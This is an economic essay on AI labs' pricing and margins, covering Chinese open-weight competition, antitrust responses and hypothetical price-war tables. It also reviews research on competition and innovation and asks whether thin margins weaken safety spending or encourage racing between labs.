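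Chinese open-weight developers have put pressure on prices across the industry. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek won users from Silicon Valley to Europe as companies tried to reduce their AI bills. These developers can follow the leading labs cheaply, and some have rich backers. Korinek and Vipra list Alibaba and Tencent among Moonshot's investors. But a developer that publishes its model lets other hosts undercut its price, so it has trouble earning a margin.

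Chinese labs' access to chips may matter more than their finances. They had been using overseas data centres to get around restrictions on importing Nvidia's chips. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power entirely.

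The rule does not affect models that Chinese developers have already published, which American hosts can still run, but it could slow the arrival of better ones. A delay longer than the recent four months or so would give American labs more time to charge a premium for each new model. The effect depends on how many licences the government grants and how quickly Chinese chips improve.

### What competition authorities have done

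Competition authorities have paid more attention to partnerships and access than to low prices. In July 2024 the American, British and European authorities jointly warned about control of chips, data and other inputs, and about partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers.

The FTC published a staff report in January 2025 on partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. It covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google in Anthropic. These three investors are also the companies that could best afford a price war. The staff warned that the deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for the labs to change cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs.

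On 17 January 2025 the FTC also asked for public comments on predatory pricing in general. A new chairman withdrew the request five days later. Lina Khan, who had chaired the agency when it issued the request, republished it in *Statement Regarding Request for Public Comment Re* (Khan, 2025) so that others could pursue its questions.

In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft influenced the lab but had not gained control of it. The decision did not settle whether the partnership harms competition. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's restrictions on rival AI providers' use of WhatsApp. Meta has its own AI assistant in WhatsApp, so the case raises a problem similar to bundling. Even a lab that charges very little can fail to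 reach people if a competitor controls the application they use.

Bloomberg's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* argues that large technology companies have the incentive and the ability to keep AI from disrupting their existing businesses. Antitrust agencies could address this without deciding whether tokens are too cheap, for example by examining exclusive contracts or whether a company favors its own models.

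### If one lab, all labs or none choose thin margins

Suppose three equal labs each sell 50 quadrillion tokens a year at $2 per million. Each spends $1 per million on inference and $30 billion a year on training, and has no other costs. Each has a gross margin of 50% and an operating profit of $20 billion. Now suppose one or all of them cut the price to $1.54 per million.

Under the table's assumptions, a lab that cuts its price alone takes a fifth of each rival's tokens, and the market does not grow. If all three labs cut their prices, customers are assumed to spend the same amount in total and so buy 30% more tokens.

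| | No lab cuts | One lab cuts | All three cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2.00 | $1.54 at one lab, $2.00 at two | $1.54 |
| Profit of the first lab | $20bn | $7.7bn | $5bn |
| Profit of each rival | $20bn | $10bn | $5bn |
| Labs that the total gross profit could support | 5 | 3 | 3 |

If no lab cuts its price, there is enough gross profit to support two more labs. Newcomers may enter, or the existing labs may spend that profit on research and leave no room for them, as in Sutton's second result. Customers pay more in the meantime, though they may get better models.

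If only one lab cuts its price, it earns less unless its sales rise a great deal. To keep its profit of $20 billion, the lab in the example would have to sell 93 quadrillion tokens. If it took all the extra sales from its rivals, each of them would be left with 29 quadrillion, too few to pay for training. So without new demand, the lab can keep its profit only by pushing its rivals into losses. The price cut would probably be legal, because a price of $1.54 is well above the cost of inference. New demand would let the lab gain without causing those losses, but it would need enough compute to serve the extra customers.

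Rivals are also unlikely to wait to match a price cut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was considering lower token prices if Anthropic lowered its own. Once rivals match a cut, each lab has an operating margin of 5%, as in the last column.

That outcome is good for customers as long as all three labs survive. No fourth lab can enter profitably at that price, and if training costs rose by a sixth while revenue stayed the same, the existing three would stop making a profit. An independent lab would probably be the first to leave, because a company like Google could cover its AI losses with profits from other businesses. The two remaining labs could then raise their prices, unless open-weight models were good enough for customers to switch to.

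## Whether thin margins serve the public: access, research and safety

Altman argues that society gains from cheap AI because more people can use it. But low prices leave labs with less money for research, and perhaps for safety work that customers never see.

### Who goes without when the price exceeds the cost

When a lab charges more for tokens than they cost to produce, some people who would have bought them at cost don't buy them. In the earlier hypothetical market, a million tokens cost $3 to produce, and each dollar added to the price cuts use by one trillion tokens a day. Customers would use 9 trillion tokens a day at cost, but only 6 trillion at $6 per million. The missing 3 trillion were worth an average of $4.50 per million to their users, or $1.50 more than they cost, so society loses $4.5 million a day. Economists call this deadweight loss. The remaining customers pay $18 million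 a day above cost, but that money goes to the labs and isn't lost to society.

The loss is smaller in practice because labs sell cheaper models and other companies host open-weight ones, so someone who can't afford a flagship model loses only the difference in quality.

Some people cannot pay even the cost of inference, so a low margin does not help them. A lab can serve them for free only if someone else pays, such as advertisers, investors or customers charged well above cost. In Rev's transcript of the BlackRock talk, Altman said OpenAI's move into advertising might not be the most profitable choice but fits its aim of making intelligence abundant.

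### Low prices when compute is scarce

Altman's main argument about access concerns supply. In September 2024 he wrote that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a resource "that wars get fought over" and "mostly a tool for rich people", as Fortune (2024) reported. His remedy is to build more data centres, so his argument supports adding compute, which thinner margins do not do.

Suppose the labs in the hypothetical market can produce only 6 trillion tokens a day. At $6 per million, customers want exactly that much. At $4 they want 8 trillion, so the labs can't meet a quarter of the demand and have to ration tokens with queues or usage limits.

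| | Price of $6 | Price of $4 with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used a day | 6 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Value to users | $54m | $48m |
| Customers pay | $36m | $24m |
| Customers' net gain | $18m | $24m |

The table assumes that the limits fall equally on all uses. Customers as a group gain from the lower price, but the tokens produce $6 million less value because some go to people who value them less. That loss might be acceptable if what people will pay is a poor guide to what they need. For example, a bank that wants better slides can outbid a clinic in a poor country, but a usage limit helps the clinic only if the lab decides to favour it.

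A lab that underprices scarce tokens therefore has to do some of the central planning that Altman dislikes. In a post quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that with limited compute, society might have to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has spoken of "very tough trades" over projects that the company lacks the compute to pursue, according to Tunguz (2026). Tunguz adds that Anthropic limited its newest model to about forty organisations, for both security and capacity reasons. Tunguz also expects labs to favour their most profitable or strategic customers. Favouring those customers could exclude more people than a high price would.

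Altman has also suggested a "compute budget" to widen access (Techedt, *OpenAI CEO proposes ‘compute budget’ to widen AI access*). A budget that gave everyone an allowance they could sell would work at any margin. Tokens would still go to the people who would pay most for them, but those who sold their share would be paid.

High prices also encourage companies to build the data centres that end a shortage. The access argument for thin margins is therefore much stronger once compute is plentiful.

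### What research money costs society

Low prices now can lead to worse models later, because a lab's gross margin pays for training. But funding research through higher prices also causes deadweight loss. The next table uses the earlier hypothetical market and assumes that labs can buy all the compute they want at $3 per million tokens.

| Price per million | Gross margin | Gross profit a day | Value of lost use a day | Lost use per dollar of gross profit |
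|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 25% | $8.0m | $0.5m | 6 cents |
| $6.00 | 50% | $18.0m | $4.5m | 25 cents |
| $7.50 | 60% | $20.3m | $10.1m | 50 cents |

A monopolist would charge $7.50, which brings in $2.3 million more a day than a price of $6 but eliminates $5.6 million of use. A moderate margin is a fairly cheap way to pay for research, but raising it the last few points to a monopolist's level is very expensive.

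At $6, the research is worth its cost if each dollar spent on it brings society at least $1.25 of benefit. That may not be hard to achieve, because rivals soon copy a new model and their customers benefit too.

### The inverted U

Profits can pay for research, but a comfortable company may feel little need to do any. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence that innovation is highest at an intermediate level of competition. They followed 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the average number of US patents per company, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often. Their measure of competition was one minus the industry's average margin, where

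margin = (operating profit − cost of capital) ÷ sales

and capital cost 8.5% a year. This gave 354 observations, each for one industry in one year. As competition increased, patenting first rose and then fell, an inverted U. The peak was at a margin of about 5%. In their preferred equation, an industry with a margin of 10% produces about 36% fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with a margin of 1% produces about 31% fewer.

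Aghion and colleagues explain the curve with a model of two firms that are either level or one step apart. In a hypothetical example, a lab with a clear lead earns $20 billion a year and the lab behind it earns nothing. If the two labs are level, their earnings depend on how strongly they compete.

| | Mild competition: level labs earn $8bn each | Tough competition: level labs earn $1bn each |
|---|---|---|
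| Gain to a level lab from pulling ahead | $12bn | $19bn |
| Gain to a lagging lab from catching up | $8bn | $1bn |

Tough competition gives evenly matched firms a strong reason to innovate to escape it, but gives a firm that has fallen behind little reason to catch up. When competition is mild, firms are evenly matched most of the time, so more competition increases innovation. When competition is already tough, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other is slow to follow, so more competition reduces innovation.

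Innovation can also affect competition, since a successful inventor may come to dominate an industry. Aghion and colleagues allowed for this by using changes in competition that came from policy, including privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market, and found that the curve hardly changed.

Other researchers have had mixed results.

- *Innovation and competition* (2012) uses the same British data and finds a break in the early 1980s, after the United States set up a new appeals court for patent cases. More competition went with more innovation up to 1982, and there was no relationship afterwards.
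- Hashmi (2011), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a positive relationship among 7,789 American manufacturers. The published version, Hashmi (2013), used exchange rates to isolate changes in competition and reported a mildly negative one. A result that changes sign between versions is weak evidence for either.
- Correa et al. found faster technological progress in more competitive American manufacturing industries.
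- Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation*, fitted a different kind of curve to the original data and still found an inverted U, with a probability above 99%. But this depended on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry.

Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen review this research in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021). They think the inverted U has held up reasonably well, although the relationship is more often positive than negative. They report that innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. But they also cite a study of prosecuted American cartels that found more innovation while the cartels were operating, apparently because their profits relieved a shortage of money for research.

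### What the curve implies for labs

The margin in the study is what remains after paying for capital, so the result does not mean that labs should aim for an operating margin of 5%. A lab that owned Epoch AI's typical data centre and had Anthropic's other costs would spend about 9% of its revenue on capital if capital cost 8.5% a year. It would therefore need an operating margin of about 14% to match the peak.

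The measure also works badly for labs, because heavy research spending can make a lab's operating margin thin even if it faces little competition. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 would make its market look more than perfectly competitive, despite its high gross margin.

The model is more useful than the 5% figure. It predicts that when followers can easily copy leaders, innovation peaks at a higher level of competition. Labs copy each other within months, so competition may harm research less in AI than in most industries.

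Griffith and Van Reenen note that if financial markets work well, a firm with a profitable idea can fund it by borrowing or selling shares, without earning profits first. OpenAI was raising $110 billion in early 2026 while making large losses. Thin margins therefore need not limit a lab's current research, as long as investors expect better margins later.

Altman's word "forever" undermines that expectation. If investors want 9% a year on $110 billion, they need $9.9 billion of yearly profit. That takes $33 billion of revenue at a net margin of 30%, or $198 billion at 5%. Investors might accept the lower margin if they expect sales to reach that level, but a promise of permanently low margins makes research harder to finance than a temporary price cut.

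### Safety that customers do not see

Customers can judge whether a model writes good code much more easily than whether the lab tested it for dangerous behaviour or protected its parameters from theft. A failure in testing or security may also hurt people who never bought anything from the lab. A lab short of money could therefore find this work easy to cut.

Airlines have a similar problem, because passengers cannot inspect maintenance. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. An airline in the sample had an average of 1.35 accidents a year, and only 0.17 fatal ones. Rose modelled the expected number of accidents as

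expected accidents = departures × accident rate

where the accident rate depended on the airline's operating margin in the previous year, its experience, the length and location of its flights, and general changes over time. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking the cost of an accident for its cause. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among small and midsize carriers. They also had more incidents, which are hazards that cause no serious harm.

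Price competition did not necessarily make flying more dangerous, though. The United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and Rose found that accident rates through 1986 were close to the earlier trend or slightly below it, according to the Cato Institute. Federal safety rules stayed in force, which may have kept airlines from saving money on safety.

Madsen's later study covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Madsen told BYU News that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% difference between performance and the target, in either direction, reduced the likelihood of an accident by 7%. Managers just short of a target may be the most tempted to spend less on safety, and a lab with a healthy margin can be in that position too.

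Research on banks suggests another way competition could increase risk. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why American banks ran into serious trouble in the 1980s, after decades in which deposit insurance had seemed to work. A bank's licence is valuable if competition is limited, and the owners lose it if the bank fails. Keeley hypothesised that growing competition made the licence less valuable, so banks took more risks and held less capital. Insured depositors had little reason to object. In an earlier version, Keeley (1988) tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. The results supported the hypothesis, though later studies of banks have reached mixed conclusions.

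The same reasoning applies to a lab. Cutting a safety measure pays if

money saved > added chance of disaster × value of the lab's future profits

Suppose dropping a safety measure saves a lab $2 billion but adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would end the company. A lab that considers only its own finances, and not the harm to anyone else, would keep the measure if its future profits were worth $500 billion, because the expected loss from dropping it would be $5 billion. If its future profits were worth $50 billion, the expected loss would be only $0.5 billion, and the lab would drop the measure.

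Here total profit matters more than the margin. If Altman's plan succeeded, even a thin margin would give OpenAI a large profit to protect. The danger is greater if the margin stays thin and sales volume stays low.

There is little evidence on the labs themselves, because there are only a few and their accounts cover only a few years. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that a high gross margin does not remove competitive pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will not slow development unless the whole industry does. It also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI.

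### Why high margins can reward racing

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build a powerful AI first. In the model, a team that takes fewer precautions is more likely to win, but its AI is more likely to cause a disaster. The risk of disaster rises as teams care more about beating each other, and usually as more teams join. It can also rise when teams know more about their rivals' progress.

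A simplified example with two labs shows how profit can affect safety. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If one cuts its precautions, its chance of winning rises to 60% and its chance of causing a disaster to 10%. Winning is worth $100 billion, and a disaster leaves both labs with nothing.

| Value of coming second | Expected value if careful | Expected value if careless |
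|---|---|---|
| $0 | $47.5bn | $54.0bn |
| $80bn | $85.5bn | $84.4bn |

The lab cuts its precautions if coming second is worth less than about $68 billion. High margins that only the leader can earn make such cuts more likely. Those margins might pay for more safety work while giving the lab a stronger reason to rush.

Thin margins can also make the race worse if the lab in second place cannot survive on them. In Aghion and colleagues' model, tough competition between firms with similar technology raises the reward for pulling ahead, which encourages research. The same reward gives labs a reason to skip precautions. Safety rules that bind every lab would avoid this trade-off better than either high or low margins, because no lab would fall behind by following them.

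### Promises that depend on profit

A lab can also serve the public by giving away part of its profit. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. A lab that kept its margins low would probably never have reached the cap, so the nonprofit would have received nothing under this arrangement.

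OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, and that stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. In Stripe's transcript, Altman says he expects the foundation to become the largest in the world, with a focus on science and on helping society adapt to AI.

Low margins would leave the foundation with less money. Suppose OpenAI had revenue of $200 billion and cut its prices enough to reduce its net profit from $50 billion to $10 billion. Ignoring tax and assuming usage stayed the same, customers would save $40 billion. If the foundation still owned 26%, its share of the profit would fall by $10.4 billion, and the other shareholders' share would fall by $29.6 billion. The public probably gains if the savings reach ordinary people, but it may not if most of the money goes to large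 companies that would have paid the old price anyway.

Another proposal is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, the company gives away nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and much larger shares of profits above that.

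In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, world output is $672 trillion, and each AI company makes a $100 billion profit on $10 trillion of revenue. The clause would apply only to profits above $672 billion, so none of the companies would pay anything. At a net margin of 30%, each would earn $3 trillion and give away about $23 billion. Thin margins would make the clause pointless, since customers would already have received the windfall as lower prices.

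But people who lose work to AI may not buy much of it. At the BlackRock summit, Altman said that AI could upset the balance of power between labour and capital and that nobody knew what to do about it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). The following month OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper with ideas on topics ranging from taxes to the length of the working day. Goldman (2026) reports that critics called it a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Taxes would at least avoid one weakness of caps, foundation stakes and windfall clauses, because a government can tax the gains from AI wherever they end up, including in the profits of companies that buy cheap tokens.
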